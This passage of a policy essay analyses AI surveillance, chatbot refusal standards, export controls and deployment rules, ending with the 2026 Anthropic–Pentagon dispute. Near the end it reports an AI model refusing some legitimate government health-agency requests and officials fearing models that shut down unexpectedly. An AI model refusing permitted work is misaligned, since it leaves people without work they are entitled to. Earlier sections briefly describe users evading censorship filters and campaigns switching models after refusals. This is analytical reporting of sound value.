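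Fear can also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) combined two Chinese pilot projects with national surveys taken at around the same time. Compliance rose when surveillance was new and then declined, even where the authorities reinforced the surveillance. Chen and Zhan think people get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk. In Iran, according to Biometric Update's *Iran shares more on using facial recognition to police hijabs*, experts doubted how well the police could use facial recognition and thought its purpose was to scare people into compliance. If that was its purpose, it failed to deter many women.

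The more serious reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian comes from *AI-tocracy*, which found that Chinese police purchases of facial recognition do seem to have reduced unrest. Any backlash didn't cancel the benefit. But this supports the argument about unreliable AI only if the software was unreliable and worked anyway, for instance because people feared it.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, suggests that fear of being watched is not the main way surveillance reduces protest. It used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the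 most heavily monitored spots, but some may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away. If fear were the main cause, visible cameras should have reduced protests citywide even without the software. The software seems to matter because it lets the police identify organisers and stop them early, which requires it to name the right people most of the time.

The evidence is correlational, and cities that buy facial recognition may also have better police. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in an interview with Cheung (2024) that China's control of its population owes less to AI than to its huge network of people. Recognising a known organiser is the kind of task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well, so the success of these purchases doesn't show that a regime can benefit from software that is bad at picking out unknown dissidents.

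### Errors that autocracies try to avoid

China's government is stricter about AI that answers questions from the public. A chatbot might describe the Tiananmen Square massacre or insult the country's leader, and millions of people could see a screenshot. Since 2022, large platforms have had to register algorithms that can influence public opinion and keep the registrations current. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the later rules for generative AI add human review of politically sensitive functions, and that major updates can lead to a new security review.

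A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out the tests a chatbot must pass before release. Companies must prepare at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. They then test it on a sample of at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

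Under the standard, a chatbot could fail to refuse 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. If it then received a million such questions a day, it could answer 50,000 of them. Even a perfect score on 300 questions would only make a true failure rate above about 1% unlikely. Companies have reason to be stricter than the standard, because Chinese law makes them responsible for whatever gets past their filters, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Users of Chinese social media have long tried to get past filters, for example by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official euphemism for censorship. Platforms used to employ thousands of people to catch such tricks.

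This strictness is compatible with a low cost ratio, and may even result from one. A government that fears misses far more than false positives can let its police lower the threshold on a facial recognition system, because the extra errors mostly harm innocent people. A company can make its chatbot refuse more requests, but some of the errors the government fears will remain even when the chatbot refuses as much as it can without becoming useless. The regime is "error-tolerant" only about one kind of error, in uses where the harm falls on other people, so the same attitude can speed up the adoption of software that searches for suspects and slow down the adoption of software that talks to citizens.

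The delay for chatbots was short, though. The Chinese company Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and censorship was only one possible reason for the gap. By March 2025 China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

Security services can also reject software that doesn't work. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to read the news, pick out activists and forecast protests. The Insider reports that the contractor couldn't build a stable version, so the project was suspended and duty officers kept using their older tools. Nobody has published Pauk's error rates, and it may have failed for reasons unrelated to its errors. Still, a secret police force could have been an early user of unreliable AI and instead went back to doing the work by hand. False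 alarms would also have used up officers' time, as they did in Xinjiang.

Armies have more to lose from errors, because a weapon that misidentifies its target may hit their own side. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts. Many of the experts worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and AI systems that commanders couldn't trust. Wrongful flags in Xinjiang did the same state very little harm, but a wrong decision about an incoming aircraft could kill one of its own pilots or start a war.

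A 2025 CSET study examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The military was evidently buying a lot of AI despite the doubts its experts had expressed in journals. The notices don't show how accurate the systems had to be, and many military uses of AI, such as predicting when an engine needs repair, can tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous in a missile.

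## What this means for export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they sell certain goods, software or services abroad. The best-known controls on AI restrict only the most powerful chips. These controls may miss error-tolerant users altogether, because a security service that can work with crude software doesn't need to import the best software.

A government can restrict a sale because of the product's performance, the buyer's name or the buyer's purpose:

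| Basis of the control | Main example | How a buyer of crude surveillance could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | US limits on advanced AI chips | Use older chips, cheap cameras and downloadable models |
| Named buyer | The US Entity List | Buy through a company that isn't on the list |
| End use | The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 | Hide the purpose, or find an exporter who doesn't ask |

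An export limit based on performance could block more careful users while still letting a repressive state buy what it needs. Suppose a government banned exports of any system with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The security service in the worked example tolerated a rate of up to 1.98%, so it could still buy a system that met its needs. The user who weighed both errors equally and the court that followed Blackstone would have to do without. No government sets its limits by accuracy, and a limit on chips affects accuracy only indirectly, but buyers who need less precision still lose less when the best technology is off limits.

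The United States first restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, after the NSA had ranked Pakistani phones in 2012 and IJOP had named people for the camps in 2017. Recognising a face takes a far smaller model than holding a conversation, and that model can run on a cheap chip. Chip limits probably matter more for language models that read everyone's messages, because these need much more computing power for each person under surveillance. A crude system also produces more flags for police to handle, so a state with too few police could still be hampered if it can't get a better one.

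### The law in late 2026

American limits on chip sales to China have loosened and tightened several times. In August 2025 President Trump announced a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell China restricted chips in return for 15% of the revenue, according to an Associated Press investigation, *The U.S. keeps warning about China’s surveillence tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025). Since January 2026 the government has reviewed applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. It has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan.

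China's own government then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In early November, about 600,000 of the chips bound for the mainland were still in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without saying why.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Burke and colleagues count four attempts in Congress to close this gap between September 2024 and September 2025. More than 100 lobbyists tried to influence the outcome, and all four failed. The Commerce Department then acted by regulation in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies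 headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The department also added licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared buyers there would pass them on.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could let Chinese companies use roughly 760 of them without reaching the threshold. If one chip could handle the video from 100 cameras, those chips could handle 76,000 cameras. The rule may hinder companies that train very large models, but a police force could stay well below the limit.

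The Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies can't sell American products without a licence. The restriction often covers ordinary or crude products as well as advanced ones. In October 2019 the US government listed 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over the repression in Xinjiang, including the country's two largest surveillance companies, Hikvision and Dahua. By July 2024 the list included 103 organisations added for human rights reasons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. But a listed company's subsidiary may not be on the list. The Bureau published a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January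 2027.

Products made for police come under much older rules. After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the United States restricted sales to China of police equipment such as restraints, shields and batons. The restrictions don't mention security cameras or facial recognition, and five bills to update them failed between 2006 and 2013. Burke and colleagues found that regulators warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while broadly allowing technology companies to sell servers and software to Chinese police.

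In July 2024 the Bureau proposed two new licence requirements for exporters. The first would cover facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance or for scanning crowds, unless the buyer was in a NATO country or one of five others that the National Law Review lists, such as Japan and Australia. The second would cover sales of anything on the Bureau's list of controlled products to police, prisons and similar bodies in countries under a US arms embargo. Officials would judge each application by the risk of human rights abuse, not the product's accuracy. The second requirement would leave out some repressive states, such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt, because they aren't under a US arms embargo.

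The proposal never took effect. Burke and colleagues say it stalled after lobbyists, lawyers and politicians pushed back, and FR Tracker (2024), a database of US regulations, lists no final rule for it.

The European Union comes closer to controlling end use. Under Article 5 of its 2021 regulation, exporters must get approval to sell surveillance products that aren't on any control list if they know, or in some cases suspect, that the buyer will use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls things that the United States doesn't.

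The EU's guidelines, quoted in WorldECR (2024), still limit the rule to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thinks this might include facial recognition. But a camera in plain sight on a lamp post may not count as covert, and an ordinary server is not specially designed for surveillance. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives exporters a reason not to ask. The guidelines try to counter this. According to a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, exporters should consider how a buyer could misuse the product and look into everyone involved before each sale.

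### The false positives of an export control

An official deciding which exports to block faces the same trade-off as a police force using a watchlist, because stopping harmful sales can mean stopping harmless ones too. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who began drafting a rule on surveillance exports in 2016, told Burke and colleagues that 99% of the uses of cameras, facial recognition and similar products are "perfectly benign". If 1% of sales are harmful, a total ban blocks 99 harmless sales for every harmful one. It makes sense only if the government considers allowing a harmful sale more than 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran American export controls under President Obama, asked whether the country should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 would store data about a dissident. That ban would make sense only if the government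 considered allowing the harmful sale more than 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

The base rate of sales that help repression is higher among certain buyers than among all buyers. If half of all sales to police in embargoed countries helped repression, a control on those sales would have a precision of 50%. In 11 of the 22 comments that the Bureau received in an earlier consultation, in 2020, the commenters preferred controls on end users and end uses to lists of products, partly because technology changes faster than the lists.

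A licence requirement is also much milder than a ban, because a harmless sale can still go ahead after some paperwork. The Bureau expected its 2024 proposal to lead to fewer than 200 extra applications, each taking about half an hour to fill in, or less than 100 hours of work. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the proposal would "slow business considerably" and drive away harmless customers. The Bureau's estimate leaves out the time companies would spend checking customers and the sales they would abandon, so the true burden would be higher. But the small number of applications suggests that the rule would have affected little direct trade, perhaps because police in these countries mostly buy through resellers or from somewhere else.

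### Whether controls have slowed surveillance

Sanctions seem to have contributed to the slowdown in American sales to Chinese police from 2019. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the United States imposed sanctions.

It is less clear that the controls limited what the police could do. Kang found from procurement records that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing systems. Contracts to maintain equipment and software from IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and other American companies are still widespread, often with third parties. In 2022 Dell and VMware were still selling storage and cloud software to police, and to bodies that supplied police with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang. Hikvision and Dahua are on the Entity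 List but use Amazon's cloud to offer surveillance to customers outside China. In *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, Peterson and Hoffman (2022) conclude that supply chains are too opaque to tell how well the controls are working.

Controls might have achieved more if they had come earlier. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that "China's capability was close to zero" without American products. Engineers who had worked on Xinjiang's systems said foreign software was irreplaceable then. But the American government was promoting these sales at the time. In 2007 the Commerce Department held a webinar on how to sell to China's security market and offered market plans for $35.

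By the time companies and governments restricted sales, the buyers often no longer needed the original suppliers. IBM says it cut ties with its Chinese agent Landasoft in 2014 and has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Landasoft went on to sell Xinjiang's police a platform copied from IBM's. If error-tolerant users buy early, as the argument implies, this will tend to happen again, because regulators usually wait for evidence of abuse.

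Export controls may have had some effect in Russia. The Insider reports that sanctions force Russia to import chips through semi-legal schemes and pay a premium for them. It also reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI, though that is still more than a million cameras. Poor management could also explain the delay, as the failure of the FSB's Pauk suggests.

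### Other suppliers and downloadable models

A government that can't buy surveillance technology from the United States can usually buy it elsewhere. Peterson and Hoffman list producers in China, Sweden, Germany, Israel, Russia, Japan and South Korea, and describe Chinese companies offering discounted or free equipment in Latin America. According to The Insider, China supplies Russia, Iran and North Korea with processors and ready-made algorithms, and Russian facial recognition software has been found in Iran. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 language model entirely on Huawei's chips.

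Error tolerance makes it easier to switch suppliers. Suppose an export control leaves a buyer with a substitute whose false positive rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. A careful police force might have to stop using the technology. The security service in the worked example would carry on, although it would have to process ten times as many innocent people. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) cites a related argument by the economist Martin Beraja that controls must put real pressure on repressive leaders, and that symbolic ones won't affect a regime that depends little on trade with the countries imposing them.

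Controls can still hinder surveillance to some extent, because American companies make much of the hardware in other countries' surveillance systems. Technology companies reply that restrictions push China to develop its own hardware. That may be true, but China has refused to let in hundreds of thousands of approved H200 chips, which suggests that its government intends to do this anyway.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take back the copies. The United States created a control on model weights in January 2025, said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule containing it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. That control exempted published weights and covered only the most advanced models, so it would not have stopped a police force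 from downloading a published model. ChatGPT refused to plan the propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, but The Insider reports that OpenAI found that the same campaign used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

But a model is only one part of a police system. IJOP also needed checkpoints, phone records, databases and many officials. The maintenance contracts Kang found suggest that Chinese police still depend on outside companies to keep their servers and databases running. Controls on these services might hinder a police force more than controls on AI models would, but the services are hard to tell apart from those the same companies provide to banks and hospitals.

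### Would better tools spare innocent people?

Refusing to sell accurate software could increase the number of innocent people who suffer. It depends on what the buyer does instead. Suppose that the security service in the worked example wants a system with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that a control leaves it with one at 1%:

| What happens | Targets detained | Others detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
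| The service gets the better system | 990 | 9,999 | 10,989 |
| It uses the crude system and acts on every flag | 990 | 99,990 | 100,980 |
| It uses the crude system but has no room for more than 10,989 people | 108 | 10,881 | 10,989 |
| It gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the service can act on every flag, the export control adds about 90,000 innocent victims. If its cells are full either way, the control spares 882 targets but puts 882 other people in their place. If the crude system is too much trouble to use, the control protects everyone. If only the first and last outcomes are possible, a government can expect the control to reduce the number of detainees only if it is at least 89% confident that the service would give up on the system.

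This calculation treats every detention as equally bad. If the 990 targets are peaceful dissidents, an outside government may consider them innocent too, and their freedom may matter to everyone else in the country. Beraja told Olvera that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because better technology lets them prevent unrest before it starts. Fewer people would suffer violence, but the regime would be harder to remove. Better information can also do harm in Gregory and colleagues' model, where it leads some dictators to choose repression.

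Evidence from Xinjiang is mixed on whether more reliable products would reduce harm. Leaked emails show Landasoft's engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people classed as high-risk. A former police officer there found that cameras often misidentified people. More reliable products would have spared some of these victims. But Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officials would rather detain thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. Officers also heard that "computers cannot lie", so a reputation for accuracy might have made them even less willing to check the results.

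A seller of more accurate software can't control how the buyer uses the extra accuracy. A security service that gives fixed weights to missed targets and wrongful detentions will lower its threshold for flagging people until the least certain flag is barely worth acting on. When the software improves, the service can keep the same threshold and detain fewer innocent people, or lower the threshold and catch more targets. A service that fears missing targets will usually do some of both. Concern for innocent people is therefore a weak reason to supply better tools unless the buyer also agrees to let someone check what happens to the people flagged.

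### The same products at home

Police in democracies buy these products too, which makes a ban on selling them to other countries' police look hypocritical. The Bureau's 2024 proposal defined security end users as bodies with the authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". That definition fits London's police and American immigration agents as well as China's secret police, so the proposal distinguished them only by its list of countries.

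Peterson and Hoffman recommend that the United States and its allies first show that they can use AI surveillance responsibly at home. As an example of how safeguards can matter more than the product, they cite Valenciennes, a French town that doesn't use all the features of its donated Huawei cameras because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Safeguards can also be removed after a sale. Myanmar's capital had 335 Huawei cameras that could alert the authorities to wanted people, and the military junta ended the country's protections against warrantless surveillance.

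Domestic sales can also help foreign police indirectly. Peterson and Hoffman point out that companies can make their software more accurate with the high-quality images from ordinary face checks, such as those at banks and gyms, and that authoritarian governments can later use that software. Selling surveillance technology to a secret police force is still harmful, but a control based only on a country's form of government would miss many error-tolerant users, including some of the British and American ones described earlier.

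### Treating surveillance like pollution

Beraja and colleagues propose regulating trade in AI like trade in other products with global externalities, meaning harm to people outside the sale, including those in other countries. When a company sells a government a surveillance system, both expect to gain, but much of the harm falls on the people under surveillance. Other countries may also be harmed if the technology helps autocracy spread. Olvera compares such regulation to rules on products that pollute or are sourced unethically.

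This approach would apply the same rules to American and Chinese exports. That fits the evidence, since purchases of either country's systems during unrest are linked to worse elections.

The comparison with pollution works less well in practice. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax every tonne equally. But the harm a camera does depends on whether it guards a gym or an internment camp. A tax high enough to deter its use in camps would also fall on benign uses, which Wolf puts at 99% of the total, while a wealthy security service might pay it anyway. So the rule would have to depend on who uses the camera and for what.

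Business would also move to exporters without the rule, as with pollution rules. To prevent this, either China would have to take part or importing countries would have to demand the same conditions from every supplier. Technical standards may be easier to start with. In 2022 Peterson and Hoffman found that Chinese companies were the only ones proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East had widely adopted those standards. A rival standard could require systems to record every search and alert, which would allow later checks regardless of who sold the equipment.

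### What an end-use control would need

Officials would first need licence applicants to state which agency will use the system, whom it will search for and what will happen to the people it flags. They could also ask about accuracy, but high accuracy shouldn't be enough for approval, because a regime can use accurate software to find peaceful critics. Officials would also have to track resellers. The Insider reports that American prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and some of its executives of helping to smuggle AI servers worth more than €2.5 billion to Chinese customers through front companies in South-East Asia.

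A buyer can also change its plans after the sale, as Myanmar shows. The November 2026 chip rule addresses this by requiring a new licence when anyone later puts chips to a restricted use, even if they had no part in the original sale. A licence for surveillance systems could include a similar condition, but someone would have to detect the change. Auditors would need records of the watchlists, the threshold, the number of alerts and how officers responded to them. A secret police force would probably refuse to provide these. The exporting government could then treat the refusal as grounds to withdraw the licence, so in practice the control would be close to a ban on sales to agencies that won't accept scrutiny.

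Withdrawing an export licence has little effect unless the supplier can then stop providing something the buyer needs. If the software runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can end access immediately, but if it runs on the buyer's computers, the supplier can stop only updates, repairs and new equipment. The Insider notes that authoritarian governments already run AI on isolated networks that no foreign company or government can reach. A careful user would soon need updates as cameras changed and the photographs in the database grew old, but an error-tolerant user could keep using the software for years as it became less accurate.

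For such users, cloud computing and technical support may be the best things to control, because suppliers have to keep providing them. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues that existing export controls have failed to address cloud computing, digital services and knowledge transfers to the companies behind surveillance in Xinjiang. The November rule covers cloud computing only when it involves large numbers of advanced chips, so a police force can still store its video on ordinary rented servers.

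## What this means for rules on deployment

An export control can't stop a government from using software that its own engineers wrote or downloaded. Rules on deployment apply to the user instead, and under the decision rule they can work in two ways. Some make false positives worse for the institution, so that it benefits from acting on a flag only if the software is more accurate. Others forbid a use no matter how accurate the software is. Both kinds need somebody who can enforce them against the police or the army, but institutions that tolerate errors often do so because nobody can enforce rules against them.

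### Making a wrongful flag expensive

Compensation is the most direct way to make false positives cost the institution more. If a share $q$ of wrongly flagged people win an award that costs the institution $K$, each false positive costs it an extra $qK$ on average. The security service in the worked example counted a miss as 200 times worse than a wrongful detention, so it would wait for 50% precision only if $qK$ were as bad for it as 199 wrongful detentions are now. If only one victim in 100 won, each award would have to be as bad for it as 19,900 wrongful detentions are now. Doubling the share of victims who win has the same effect as doubling the awards, so simple appeals can matter as much as large payments. People also need to know that software flagged them, because otherwise they have no reason to appeal.

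Other rules affect the decision less directly:

| Rule | Effect on the user's decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal and compensation | Raises the cost of a false positive | Victims may not know that software flagged them |
| Published error rates | Raise that cost only if courts, voters or the press react | The user may decide what counts as correct |
| Minimum threshold | Overrides the user's own cost ratio | A score can change its meaning when the software changes |
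| Corroboration before arrest | Raises both precision and handling costs | Officers may count a second look at the same face |
| Human review | Raises both, if the reviewer really checks | Reviewers may approve everything |
| Ban | Removes the choice, whatever the accuracy | Exceptions, and users whom the law doesn't cover |

Requiring a user to publish an error rate won't restrain them if they already know it and don't fear anyone's reaction. Where someone might react, it matters which error rate is published. Police in Western Australia advertised the tiny false-positive rate of their camera vans rather than the 3.1% of alerts that were wrong. A useful rule would require both figures and have someone outside the police force decide which alerts were correct.

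A minimum threshold works even if nobody reacts to errors, provided that someone inspects the settings. In the British laboratory tests, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 produced about 21 extra wrong results for each extra correct one. A legal minimum of 0.80 would therefore make every force behave as if a false lead were at least 1/21 as bad as a miss. But 0.80 is a setting on one company's software, and a new version or a larger database could change how many errors that setting produces. A regulator could instead set a minimum precision and leave the threshold to engineers, though that would give the user a reason to define "correct" loosely.

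Corroboration can greatly improve a poor list if the evidence is independent. Suppose the system in the worked example with 9.0% precision flags a suspect, and officers then find something 100 times as likely to turn up if the suspect is guilty, such as the stolen goods in the suspect's home. The probability of guilt rises to 90.8%, almost enough for the court that follows Blackstone. Evidence only twice as likely if the suspect is guilty raises it to 16.5%. A second look at the same face, like the detective's in Angela Lipps's case, is probably evidence of this weaker kind. A rule on corroboration should therefore specify what evidence counts. Judges can enforce the rule by refusing to sign warrants without that evidence, even if the police don't care about innocent people.

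### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Its bans on police uses have applied since February 2025, and none depends on an error rate.

The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition and other real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. These conditions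 mostly limit police to searching for particular people, the task in which live facial recognition has been most precise.

Another ban covers software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police can still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. This resembles the distinction Anastasopoulos and Lian draw between checking a known suspect and searching millions of people for an unknown one. The word "solely" weakens the ban. Officials in Xinjiang visited the people IJOP flagged, and a police force could likewise send an officer on a short visit and argue that profiling was no longer the only basis.

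The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it exempts the armies and security services that probably have the lowest cost ratios. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies for breaking the rules. Article 5 doesn't ban searches of recorded images, like the ones British police make. Such searches come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require suppliers to tell users how accurate a system is. In most cases two qualified people must also confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although a member state can exempt its police if it finds the requirement disproportionate.

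Those rules aren't in force yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The deadline for police uses moved back 16 months, to December 2027. The regulation also added two bans to Article 5 that took effect this month, but neither concerns policing. They cover sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

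A court can also restrict police use of AI without a law written for AI. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures online, identified him with facial recognition and arrested him within days. A court then fined him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. The software had identified the right man, so greater accuracy would not have helped him.

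The court could hear the case because the events took place before Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. But under a law Russia passed in June 2022, its authorities don't carry out the court's later judgments, so the police could ignore this one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement. The study also cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for protesting after the metro's cameras identified them, and that they arrested some past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun. The judgment may have more effect in countries that still accept the court, including Britain, where Anastasopoulos and Lian note that it set a precedent.

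The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, keep humans overseeing it and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements, which don't apply to national security systems. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. A January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limits suppliers instead of users, by requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

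### When a reviewer corrects the software

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer approves a share $a_T$ of the flags on real targets and a share $a_I$ of the flags on innocent people. Review then changes the precision of the list from $p$ to $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a_T}{a_I}$$

A reviewer who approves 95% of correct flags and 95% of false ones rejects one flag in 20 but leaves precision, the share of flags that are correct, unchanged. So a rejection rate can't prove that review works. To find out, an agency could slip flags with known answers into the queue and measure the share of correct flags and the share of false flags that the reviewer approves.

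Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, and the opposite mistake algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a national security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from either a person or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

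This suggests that a short training course could be worse than none, if it gives officers confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails. But the researchers couldn't assign people knowledge of AI at random, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey, and their answers didn't affect anyone's freedom.

People can also give good advice too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants underweighted the AI's predictions, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. Yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore overrule the software when it is right and accept its confident mistakes.

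It is partly rational for reviewers to put in less effort. Suppose a share $w$ of flags are wrong, a thorough check takes effort $c$, and a reviewer loses $L$ by approving a wrong flag. Checking is then worthwhile for the reviewer only when $wL > c$. Better software lowers $w$, which weakens the reason to check. If each check takes ten minutes and one flag in ten is wrong, a reviewer works 100 minutes for every error caught. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If reviewers lose nothing by approving a wrong flag, a purely selfish reviewer never checks, however bad the software is.

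Reviewers' effort also depends on which answer makes more work for them. *Bias in the loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions, required only some participants to correct the errors they flagged. Those participants put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. In Xinjiang, finding someone suspicious made more work than clearing them, and tired officials cleared nearly everyone they visited. For the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on a target, rejecting it would have taken more work than approving it. If a rule requires human review but ignores this, reviewers may give whichever answer is quicker.

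A reviewer is more likely to correct the software if they have evidence it lacked, enough time to use that evidence, and no penalty for rejecting the software's result. The EU's requirement for two reviewers can also help, but only if they work separately. If each reviewer let through one wrong match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would let through one in 25. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved a match, the second check may add almost nothing.

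For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues instead find that the best policy is to let the AI decide when it is confident and to give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's full prediction. That may suit their task, but it is riskier for arrests, where a confident mistake can put someone in jail with no officer to question about the decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies also set limits through usage policies, which customers accept in their contracts. The Pentagon tested the strength of these private rules in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

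According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic kept only two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing either one, because it can't see the military's prompts or switch off a model that the military is already running.

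The company gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but wrote that today's AI isn't reliable enough and would put both troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, an offer he said it hadn't accepted. The company refused mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The statement gives no error rate for either use, so readers can't tell how far Claude was from being reliable enough.

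The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but refused to let any company have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said the company had wanted the military to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's new contract wording did almost nothing to prevent either use.

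Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that it would stop working when soldiers needed it. Safeguards can indeed block legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them:

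- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and an order that had barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Lin's order found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. It also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.
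- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

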